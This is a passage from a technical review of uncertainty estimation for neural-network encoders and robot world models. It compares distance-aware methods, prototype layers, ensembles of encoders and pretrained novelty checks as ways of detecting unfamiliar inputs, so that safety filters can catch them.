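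They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One set of test images was real street photographs with the same corruptions, and another came from a driving simulator. The simulated training images showed four towns at midday, while the simulated test images lowered the sun to five degrees below the horizon and added increasingly heavy rain.

The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. MC dropout, one of the comparison methods, runs a single network several times with different units switched off at random.

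| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |

DUQ has only one result because its training failed on CIFAR-100 and on street scenes. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only distance-based method to beat the ordinary network consistently. This slightly overstates the result, since SNGP only matched the ordinary network on simulated driving.

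DDU's score there was worse than chance, although the same kind of density separates whole datasets well. A density measures only how unusual the features are, regardless of what the network predicts from them. Rain may make an entire road look unusual while the network still labels it correctly. SNGP probably did better because its uncertainty comes from the prediction itself.

A robot needs to know both whether an observation is unfamiliar and whether its world model's predictions are reliable. A person in its path should trigger an alarm even if the model's next few predictions are accurate. But a density-based filter that stopped the robot in every rain shower would soon annoy its operators, and these results give no evidence that density can be used to identify the showers that make predictions unreliable.

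Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each method's protection against collapse. If this protection makes the uncertainty useful, more of it should help, at least up to a point. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. DUQ's uncertainty estimates got worse as the gradient penalty got stronger (correlation −0.83). Neither SNGP nor DDU showed a clear benefit from a tighter limit. Only a method that adds a decoder and a reconstruction loss clearly improved with stronger protection (rank correlation 0.96).

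This result is weaker evidence against spectral normalization than it appears. The networks tested had three plain hidden layers, apparently without the residual connections that supply the lower bound. Without those connections, tightening the upper bound does not protect against collapse, so the theory would not predict a benefit.

### Where the benefit comes from

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) separates the effect of residual connections from that of spectral normalization. It compares encoders with neither, with residual connections alone, and with both. Each encoder's output layer was either DUE's Gaussian process or NatPN, which estimates the density of the features.

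Charpentier and colleagues' simplest test used two clusters of points side by side at the same height in a plane. Height does not help to tell the clusters apart, so an encoder can ignore it during training. Residual connections alone prevented most of the collapse, and adding spectral normalization with a loose limit made little difference. Charpentier and colleagues therefore attribute the effect mostly to the residual connections. This fits the earlier observation that a residual layer passes an unused direction through by default.

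On real images, the full constraint improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs in simple tasks, such as recognising digits, but brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. It could also make networks worse at classifying altered versions of familiar images. For example, an encoder trained on grey digits did worse on coloured ones when the constraint made it represent colour. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but the classifier had never learned to ignore it.

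Reconstruction did not prevent collapse in the tests. With a decoder attached, the encoder in the two-cluster test still squeezed the plane onto a line. This is probably because the loss covers only training points, so it trains the encoder to preserve height only as far as the heights of those points vary. A stronger reconstruction loss helped somewhat with digits but not with CIFAR images. These results are a concern for Dreamer, which relies heavily on its decoder to train the encoder to keep visual detail.

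The finding conflicts with that of Postels and colleagues, who saw a benefit from a reconstruction loss. But their clearest result came from images of digits, where Charpentier and colleagues also found some improvement. A reconstruction loss may help when images are simple enough for a small latent state to hold nearly everything in them, but it seems a poor basis for a safety guarantee on cluttered camera images.

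Training data affected detection more than the constraint did. Charpentier and colleagues compared encoders trained only on CIFAR-100 with encoders first pretrained on ImageNet, averaging detection scores over five sets of unfamiliar images. Pretraining raised NatPN's score from 85.8 to 89.1 and DUE's from 80.0 to 90.2, on a scale where 50 is chance. Broad pretraining also helped the tokenizers that Hansen and Wang tested on unseen tasks.

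Averages can hide serious failures, though. In another series of experiments, with a smaller network and no ImageNet pretraining, NatPN scored 28.9 at separating photographs of faces from CIFAR-100 images. It usually rated the faces as more familiar than new images from CIFAR-100, the dataset it was trained on. DUE scored 48.0, no better than guessing. The encoder had residual connections but no spectral normalization. The cause could be feature collapse or a poor density estimate, but residual connections alone did not make either detector reliable.

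A newer architecture can also do worse than an older one on some inputs. With NatPN, a transformer called Swin had a higher average score than the residual networks, but it scored only 93.3 on images whose pixel values were 255 times too large, while the residual networks scored 100. Transformers rescale their features as they process an image, which may hide even a very large pixel distance.

### Comparing features with learned prototypes

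Some later methods drop the distance constraint and try to organise the latent space directly. Franchi and colleagues wanted a method for driving tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image or estimating depth. They object that spectral normalization ties a network to one input size, which is inconvenient for high-resolution images.

Their alternative, LDU, adds a distinction-maximization layer near the end of the network. The layer calculates the cosine similarity between the encoder's output z and each of a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes, p:

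s = z·p / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

The rest of the network takes these similarities as input. An additional loss discourages the network from relying on just one prototype. A small extra network learns to predict the size of the main network's error.

Zhang and colleagues combined the same kind of layer with DUQ's class scores in a method called DDAR. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR images and pictures of house numbers.

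| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| LDU | 0.945 | 0.822 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.949 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.832 |

DDAR uses a single network and came close to the ensemble, but its lead over LDU and DDU was small. On CIFAR-100, DDAR led DDU by 0.003, which is less than the reported variations of 0.008 and 0.009 between runs.

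The explanation for why the prototype layer should prevent feature collapse is weak. Zhang and colleagues describe the layer as distance-preserving, but they prove only an upper bound, which does not rule out collapse. No set of prototypes can separate two images that the encoder has mapped to the same state. Training the prototypes and the encoder together may discourage collapse on familiar images, but there is no guarantee that it does so on new ones.

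Cosine similarity loses further information because it ignores vector length. The states (1, 2) and (10, 20) have the same similarity to every prototype, even if the second is far outside the familiar range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not provide a deep theoretical understanding of feature collapse.

Franchi and colleagues showed that accuracy alone is not enough to test such methods. They trained two small networks, one with the prototype layer and one without, on a pair of crescent-shaped classes. Both classified about 99 per cent of points correctly, but the features of the two classes overlapped much more in the network without the layer.

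### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained network as it is and look for a layer where the features have not yet collapsed. They measure how much the features vary within each class, as a share of their total variation:

c = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and tr sums the variances. When c is close to zero, the features of each class have shrunk almost to a point. Among the layers where c is above 0.2, the method selects the one where the nearest class centre most accurately predicts an image's class. It then compresses that layer's features and fits a density to them, much as DDU does at the end of a network.

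In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the drop below 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the drop came earlier, but some layers before the drop identified classes well. A designer might therefore get the main benefit of spectral normalization by choosing one of those layers instead.

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested this by training networks on handwritten digits and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, had an AUROC of 0.93 using its last feature layer and 1.00 using an earlier one. A residual network scored 0.99 whether it used spectral normalization, an earlier layer or neither, so the task was too easy to rank the methods. On CIFAR-10, using the earlier layer also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell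 only from 96.0 to 95.8 per cent.

This approach has a practical advantage for robots because an engineer could fit a density to an earlier layer of an existing encoder, whereas spectral normalization would require retraining the world model. The measurements by Fang and colleagues on LeWorldModel are another reason to look inside the encoder.

Choosing the layer would be harder, because c requires class labels, which robot recordings usually lack. c also measures the spread of familiar images, so it detects neural collapse and is only a proxy for feature collapse. An earlier method by Jimenez and Katzfuss needs no class labels, predicts continuous quantities, and combines models fitted to all the intermediate layers. Neither method can recover information that the network discarded before the layers the method uses.

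### Recent tests outside image classification

SNGP has done well in a more exact test. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 datasets from real tables of measurements and generated the answers from known random processes. They could therefore calculate how uncertain a predictor should be and compare that with the estimates of 17 methods. SNGP and a Gaussian process with a separate noise model came closest to the calculated values.

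Most of the methods captured the range of plausible answers better than they captured the predictor's systematic errors. The same weakness lets an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction. SNGP's success on tabular data is also weak evidence about how it would perform on camera images. A network need not compress a table with a few columns, so the dimension objection may not apply to such tables.

Work on newer image networks has not removed that objection. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) adds a spectrally normalized output stage to vision transformers. The paper acknowledges that this normalization constrains only the output stage and sets only an upper bound on how much that stage can stretch distances. The transformer can therefore still map two different images to the same features before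 they reach the output stage.

### Tests in control

Researchers have applied related ideas to reinforcement learning. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) cites DARL, which uses distance-aware uncertainty when an agent learns only from recordings. Charpentier and colleagues cite their earlier study of uncertainty in reinforcement learning, which used similar output layers.

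The closest work to a latent safety filter is *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), in which Yu, Li and colleagues trained Dreamer on images of a car avoiding an obstacle, using only drives without collisions. The recordings contained many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other choices would have caused a crash. As a result, the dynamics model was not sensitive enough to steering near the obstacle and predicted nearly the same next state for a safe turn and a dangerous one.

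The result resembles feature collapse, but it happens in the dynamics model and concerns actions. An unfamiliar action leads to a familiar predicted state, so a detector that examines the prediction does not flag it. As Yu and colleagues moved the steering further from the recorded choices, the average distance from the prediction to its nearest recorded neighbours never reached the alarm threshold. Ensemble disagreement rose on average but sometimes fell for individual examples.

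They also derive a condition under which an alarm must fail. Suppose that changing an action by one unit moves the true next latent state by at least m but the predicted one by at most L, with L smaller than m. Let e be the model's error for the recorded action, γ the margin between that action's alarm score and the threshold, and K the most the score can change per unit of latent distance. Within the range where these limits hold, any change of action d that satisfies

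(E + e) / (m − L) < d ≤ γ / (K·L)

produces a prediction error greater than E without raising the alarm. With m = 1, L = 0.2, e = 0.02, γ = 0.1 and K = 1, every change between 0.4 and 0.5 gives an error above 0.3 that the detector accepts.

Their remedy is a training penalty that applies when the prediction's sensitivity to the action falls below a chosen level g:

max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂a‖²)

Here F is the predicted next state and a is the action. This works like the half of DUQ's gradient penalty that discourages small gradients. Yu and colleagues apply it only to well-recorded transitions, because making the model more sensitive elsewhere could amplify its errors. They report better detection of unfamiliar transitions and safer planning in obstacle avoidance, robot manipulation and navigation with a real robot.

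As they point out, the penalty makes predictions more responsive but not necessarily more accurate. It also doesn't protect the encoder from feature collapse, and even their measure of an action's true effect relies on encoding the image that follows the action.

None of these studies put a distance-preserving encoder into an image-based world model and measured how often a safety filter then missed an unfamiliar object, so the benefit for latent safety filters has not yet been demonstrated. The simulated car would be an easy place to test it. Researchers could train the same world model with and without residual connections, and with and without spectral normalization, then add obstacles of different sizes that are absent from the recordings. They would need to count crashes as well as measure latent distances, since an encoder can separate a new obstacle from everything familiar while the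 dynamics models all still predict a clear road.

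## Ensembles of encoders

Engineers can train several encoders and hope that they discard different information, instead of trying to make one encoder keep every difference. Each encoder in the ensemble receives the raw camera image, so two images that one encoder maps to nearly the same latent state may get clearly different states from another. The proof that extra dynamics models cannot reveal feature collapse does not apply here, because it requires every ensemble member to receive the same latent state.

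The two-number encoder, z = x₁ + w·x₂, shows how an ensemble helps. Suppose three encoders have the weights w = 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 for the warning light, which never came on during recording. All three map the familiar input (0.4, 0) to the state 0.4. When the light comes on with a brightness of 3, they give 0.7, −0.5 and 1.9. The state 0.7 alone would look like an ordinary scene with the obstacle somewhere else, but the differences between the three states indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

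Ensemble members can disagree even when they all map the new input to a familiar state. With w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, the lit warning light gives 0.7 and 0.1, both within the familiar range, so each encoder maps the light to a different obstacle position. Similarly, two encoders might map an unseen maze to different training mazes.

Weight decay can remove this advantage. After 5,000 steps that each multiply the weights by 0.999, the three original encoders output about 0.402, 0.394 and 0.410. The gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 2.4 to 0.016, so the ensemble again fails to detect the unfamiliar observation. Adding more encoders would not help, since weight decay pulls all of them towards the same value.

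All the disagreement in this example comes from the random starting weights. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) traces the spread of an ensemble's predictions to two sources of noise in those weights. Removing an unhelpful source can make the ensemble better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a larger spread does not always improve detection. The theory applies to very wide networks whose training is almost linear, though some of the effects also appeared in ordinary training.

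An ensemble of encoders still compresses the image. Ten encoders for the simulated car would produce 5,440 numbers from 49,152 pixel values, so by Brouwer's theorem some pairs of different images would share a latent state in every encoder. If the encoders were linear, preserving every direction of change in the image would take at least 91 of them.

### Comparing members that use different coordinates

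The states 0.7, −0.5 and 1.9 are comparable only because all three encoders represent the obstacle's position in the same way. Separately trained encoders usually represent it differently. One might learn z = x₁ and another z = 1 − x₁, and a dynamics model could work equally well with either. Their states are equal when x₁ is 0.5 and differ by 0.8 when it is 0.9. This difference comes from the choice of coordinates, so it doesn't measure the encoders' uncertainty about the observation.

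*SEMASIA* (2026), a collection of latent representations from about 1,700 pretrained vision models, addresses the same problem. Encoders that differ in architecture, training set, objective or even just random seed can produce latent states with similar content but incompatible geometry.

An engineer could use familiar images to fit a conversion between two latent spaces. If the second encoder is z = 1 − x₁ + 0.3·x₂, it gives the lit warning light the state 1.5. The engineer can subtract this from 1 to get −0.5, and compare that with the first encoder's 0.7. The type of conversion is harder to choose for real encoders. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares five copies of each of several autoencoders, trained from different seeds, and finds that no type of conversion works best for all architectures and datasets.

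*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) uses a fixed set of familiar inputs, called anchors. It describes every other input by its similarity to each anchor within each encoder's latent space, so the descriptions can be compared across encoders. However, both approaches rely on familiar data, and a conversion that is accurate for familiar images may be wrong for an unfamiliar one. That error could cause a false alarm or hide a real difference.

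It is usually simpler to compare outputs that mean the same thing for every member.

| Output compared | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|
| Decoded images | A small object that adds little to the average pixel difference, or one that every decoder leaves out |
| Predicted rewards | Anything that doesn't affect the task's reward, such as a person standing beside the arm |
| Failure scores | A hazard unlike any labelled failure, which every classifier may score as safe |
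| Safety values | The same kind of hazard, or a real difference too small to stand out from training errors |
| Predictions in a common target space | A change that no member's encoder passes on |

Comparing failure scores takes little compute, but the scores discard most of the latent state. If a state in the two-number example is safe when z is above 0.2, the encoders that give 0.7 and 1.9 both classify the scene as safe, although their states are 1.2 apart. Only the third encoder, at −0.5, classifies it as a failure.

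Safety values can give an earlier warning because they account for later steps. But each complete world model would need its own value function, trained on its own imagined trajectories. Imperfect reinforcement learning would make those functions differ even in familiar scenes, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher.

Berger and colleagues found that a world model can also overestimate the reward when its imagined trajectories drift back to familiar states that belong to successful behaviour. Separate world models trained on the same successes might all drift the same way and predict similar rewards that are too high.

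*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) offers a starting point for building a common target space. It trains several small models to predict the encoder's features for the next image, so their predictions share the same coordinates. The models also take their input from one shared latent state, but a designer could give each its own image encoder and keep the common target. If the target features left out a mug on the table, the models could still disagree, because the mug could affect their inputs differently, but training would not reward them for representing it.

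### Latent ensembles that share an encoder

The best-known latent ensembles share a single encoder. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced LOMPO, a method that learns to control a robot from recorded images and lowers the reward wherever several latent dynamics models disagree. These models share one encoder and one decoder. At each training step, LOMPO picks one of the models at random and trains it to match the encoder's output. The group chose this design because it keeps all the models in the same latent space and takes about as much computation as training a single model.

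LOMPO closed a drawer with a real robot arm in 19 of 25 trials, while a similar method without the disagreement penalty never succeeded. This is good evidence that disagreement can steer a robot away from actions that are poorly covered in its training data, even with a shared encoder. The test did not include unfamiliar objects, so it does not show whether the ensemble would detect one.

Other methods also share one encoder across the ensemble. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) compares members by their predicted returns, but shares the encoder and decoder so that all members use the same latent space. *MOTO* (2024), a method for robot learning, trains several latent dynamics models on the output of one encoder. *InDRiVE* (2025) does much the same for simulated driving, with small predictors attached to a Dreamer model.

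Vakalis tested how well disagreement among five predictors that share a frozen encoder ranks their errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations like those the task policy visits, but 0.027 under random actions. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data gave a better overall ranking, which suggests that disagreement misses some of the novelty that the latent states still contain.

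### Why UNISafe uses small predictors

Seo and colleagues explain in an appendix why their safety filter, UNISafe, ensembles only small predictors attached to a finished world model. A world model's encoder keeps changing during training, so an ensemble of dynamics models would have to learn targets that also keep changing. Dreamer also trains its dynamics model to match a probability distribution instead of a fixed target, which makes standard ensemble training difficult.

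They tried to avoid this by training a randomly chosen member at each step, as LOMPO does, but found that the encoder learned a weaker representation. In the car test without recorded failures, this version kept 92.5 per cent of drives safe, compared with 96.7 per cent for UNISafe. It missed fewer unsafe states (2.4 against 4.9 per cent) but rejected more than twice as many safe ones (15.4 against 6.9 per cent).

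That comparison provides little evidence about separate encoders, because both versions had only one encoder. The argument about moving targets doesn't rule out separate encoders either, since completely separate world models would each learn their own target, as a single model does.

The stronger objection is the amount of computation required. For the robot-arm tasks, Seo and colleagues trained the world model for 200,000 iterations and the safety value function for another 200,000, so five complete copies would take two million. Each copy would also have to encode every camera image and predict future states while the robot is moving. By contrast, UNISafe produces a latent state and its uncertainty in under a tenth of a second on a desktop computer, and its ensemble takes 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

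However, the layer sizes that Seo and colleagues list for Jenga imply that each predictor in the ensemble has at least 28 million weights, slightly more than ResNet-50, a common image network. A few extra encoders the size of ResNet-50 would therefore not need much more memory than the existing ensemble. They would need more computation, because an image network applies each weight at many positions.

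### Separate encoders with shared parts

Training several encoders with a shared dynamics model and decoder can save computation. Each encoder must produce states that the shared parts can use, so the encoders have a common coordinate system. This is true of the two-number example if the shared dynamics model requires the obstacle's position to have a coefficient of 1. The robot could encode each camera image with every encoder, subtract the resulting states from one another and run only one imagined future.

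This would check real images but not imagined ones, for which there is nothing to encode. In a Dreamer-style model, the loss term that pulls each encoder's output towards the prediction could also make the encoders more alike. It is an open question whether they would still disagree enough for their disagreement to be a useful warning.

Ensemble members can also share their lower layers, called the trunk, so that only the upper layers are trained separately. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) trained one complete network, froze its trunk and added newly trained upper layers. The table gives AUROCs for a test with house numbers as familiar images and photographs of animals and vehicles as unfamiliar ones.

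| Members | Shared trunk | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

Five separate networks did better than 15 that shared a trunk. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the scores for a one-member ensemble differ by 0.132 between the two columns, even though it is an ordinary network in both. Valdenegro-Toro also found that the quality of a shared-trunk ensemble depended strongly on how well the trunk had trained.

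Adding four more sets of upper layers to the same trunk raised the score from 0.655 to 0.957. The trunk must therefore have kept much of the evidence of novelty, which a single set of upper layers had failed to use. This result is encouraging for ensembles that share a trunk which keeps such evidence, but the experiment didn't test a trunk that had lost it.

Sharing the trunk reduced computation by a factor of up to 2.7 for a residual network and up to 15 for a simpler one. Ensembling more layers brought the results closer to those of separate networks but saved less computation.

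*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that separately trained output layers can also learn nearly the same function when they share frozen features, labels and a loss. It adds a training objective that rewards the layers for agreeing on clean familiar images and disagreeing elsewhere. This evidence also comes from image classification, here of satellite and aerial pictures. The objective can make the layers use the features differently, but it cannot restore information that the frozen trunk has removed.

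Researchers also use partial sharing in robot world models. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a recurrent network with five separate output layers, each trained on its own random sample of the recordings. Disagreement among the output layers determines when to stop an imagined trajectory. Training on different samples can make the layers more diverse, but they all depend on the same recurrent network.

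### Disagreement can be a poor novelty score

Even when ensemble members have separate encoders, their disagreement may not be the best measure of novelty. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five complete ResNet-50 classifiers from different starting weights and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, textures and medical pictures.

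Their disagreement score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It has the same form as UNISafe's divergence. The table gives the average false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, so lower is better. Energy is a novelty score that each classifier computes from its raw outputs.

| Score | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
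| Entropy of one network | 62.1 |
| Average entropy of five networks | 57.5 |
| Disagreement among five networks | 78.8 |
| Energy of one network | 47.7 |
| Average energy of five networks | 43.4 |

Disagreement did much worse than the entropy of a single network. The networks often all made uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images, which limited how much those predictions could differ. If two classifiers both assign 50 per cent to each of two classes, their disagreement is zero. If one assigns 90 and 10 per cent and the other 10 and 90, it is 0.37. UNISafe's divergence can shrink for the same reason.

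Disagreement did best on one of the nine sets, a set of images chosen because they lead a trained classifier to make confident mistakes. This set is probably the most similar to feature collapse, which also makes later components confident. The result gives some support to using disagreement against collapse, but it comes from still images, not a robot's predictions.

Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles help mainly because their members make different mistakes as novelty detectors. If so, a robot could calculate a novelty score separately for each encoder and average the scores, without comparing latent states between encoders. In the two-number example, the states 0.7, −0.5 and 1.9 are about 0.7, 3.5 and 4.8 standard deviations from the familiar mean. The average is 3.0, which is high enough to be suspicious even though the first encoder missed the light.

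Averaging also avoids the false alarms that come from stopping whenever any member flags an image. If five independent detectors each raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar images, at least one will do so on about 23 per cent. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) likewise warns against combining yes-or-no decisions. It averages the features or raw outputs of independently trained classifiers before applying a detector, which improved detection and reduced the large variation between single networks.

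### When every encoder misses the same thing

An ensemble's value depends on how often its members fail together. Suppose each of five encoders misses a third of new objects. If their misses are independent, all five will miss about one object in 243. But if a common cause makes every encoder miss the same fifth of the objects, the ensemble will miss at least that fifth, however many members it has.

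Encoders trained for the same robot learn from the same recordings, usually with the same architecture, loss and weight decay, any of which could lead them to make the same errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) argues that such similarities keep the members' features correlated and limit how much an ensemble can improve detection. Two networks may look different only because their features are in a different order. This evidence, too, comes from image classification.

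Using different encoders may not stop the members of an ensemble from making the same mistakes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares latent dynamics models trained on different frozen vision encoders. It measures similarity by checking whether two networks place the same images near one another. After one pass through the training data, the dynamics models were less alike than their encoders, but they became more alike by the tenth. The comparison used validation trajectories, where agreement may only mean that the models have learned the same correct dynamics. It doesn't show that they would make the same mistake about a new object, but it gives a reason to test for this.

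Small ensembles can also agree by chance on inputs far from any training data, as *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) describes. The paper proposes rewarding members for giving different outputs across all possible inputs, as long as they remain accurate on the training data. Most possible camera images look like static, so learning to disagree about them may not make the members disagree about an unfamiliar object such as a mug.

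Randomized priors offer a more direct defence against weight decay. Each member adds the output of its own fixed random network to the output of its trainable network. Training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the recordings, but nothing makes the two parts cancel out on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-number example, member k would compute

z = x₁ + (w + cₖ)·x₂

where cₖ is a fixed random number. If weight decay shrinks w to zero but the fixed values are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5, the lit warning light again gives 0.7, −0.5 and 1.9.

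The random network has to receive the raw image. If it receives the output of a shared encoder that has removed the light, its output cannot change when the light comes on. Even with the raw image, it might respond more to a large shadow than to a small obstacle. Khan and Šiljak say that different encoders and randomized priors still need to be tested in world models. Neither would be enough if every member ignored the relevant evidence, as their dynamics models ignored the block's motion.

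### A pretrained encoder as a second check

An encoder trained on other data is less likely to share the blind spots of one trained only on a robot's recordings. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues use this idea to reject the wrong kind of image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. They leave DINOv2, a broadly trained vision network, unchanged and measure how far each new image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. They reject images beyond a threshold distance, set so that 99 per cent of training images pass.

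The largest reported gains came on images of colon tissue, where the check cut one detector's false-positive rate on other kinds of picture from 61.2 to 0.7 per cent. The rate for unfamiliar classes of tissue rose slightly, from 39.0 to 40.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues run the two detectors in sequence because averaging a good score with a bad one would weaken the good one. Averaging suits Xia and Bouganis's networks better because they are about equally good.

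Yang and colleagues also tested the check on chest X-rays, to see whether DINOv2 was succeeding only because it had trained on similar pictures. The check still worked, lowering the false-positive rate from 41.0 to 0.4 per cent. It did much worse when the familiar data were photographs of rocks. Outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that the false-positive rate was 52.5 per cent. Letting only 98 per cent of training images pass lowered the rate to 27.9 per cent.

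A threshold that rejects 1 per cent of familiar images may be acceptable for sorting pictures, but a robot that makes 15 decisions per second would average a false alarm about every seven seconds. These false alarms would probably come in bursts, because successive frames look alike. The robot could respond only after several rejected frames in a row, but this would delay its reaction.

All of these tests involved image classification, and they suggest that the method is better at detecting a new kind of scene than a new object in a familiar scene. On its own, DINOv2 was poor at detecting unfamiliar classes in familiar kinds of images. A mug on a familiar workbench is closer to that harder case, especially if it takes up only a small part of the image.

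A second encoder can instead learn directly from safety labels, as in the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues. Of the three designs they compared, this one let the planner reach the most goals. But the recordings included the movable block, along with labelled collisions. If an object appears in neither the recordings nor the labelled collisions, training may not make the second encoder any more likely than the first to respond to it.
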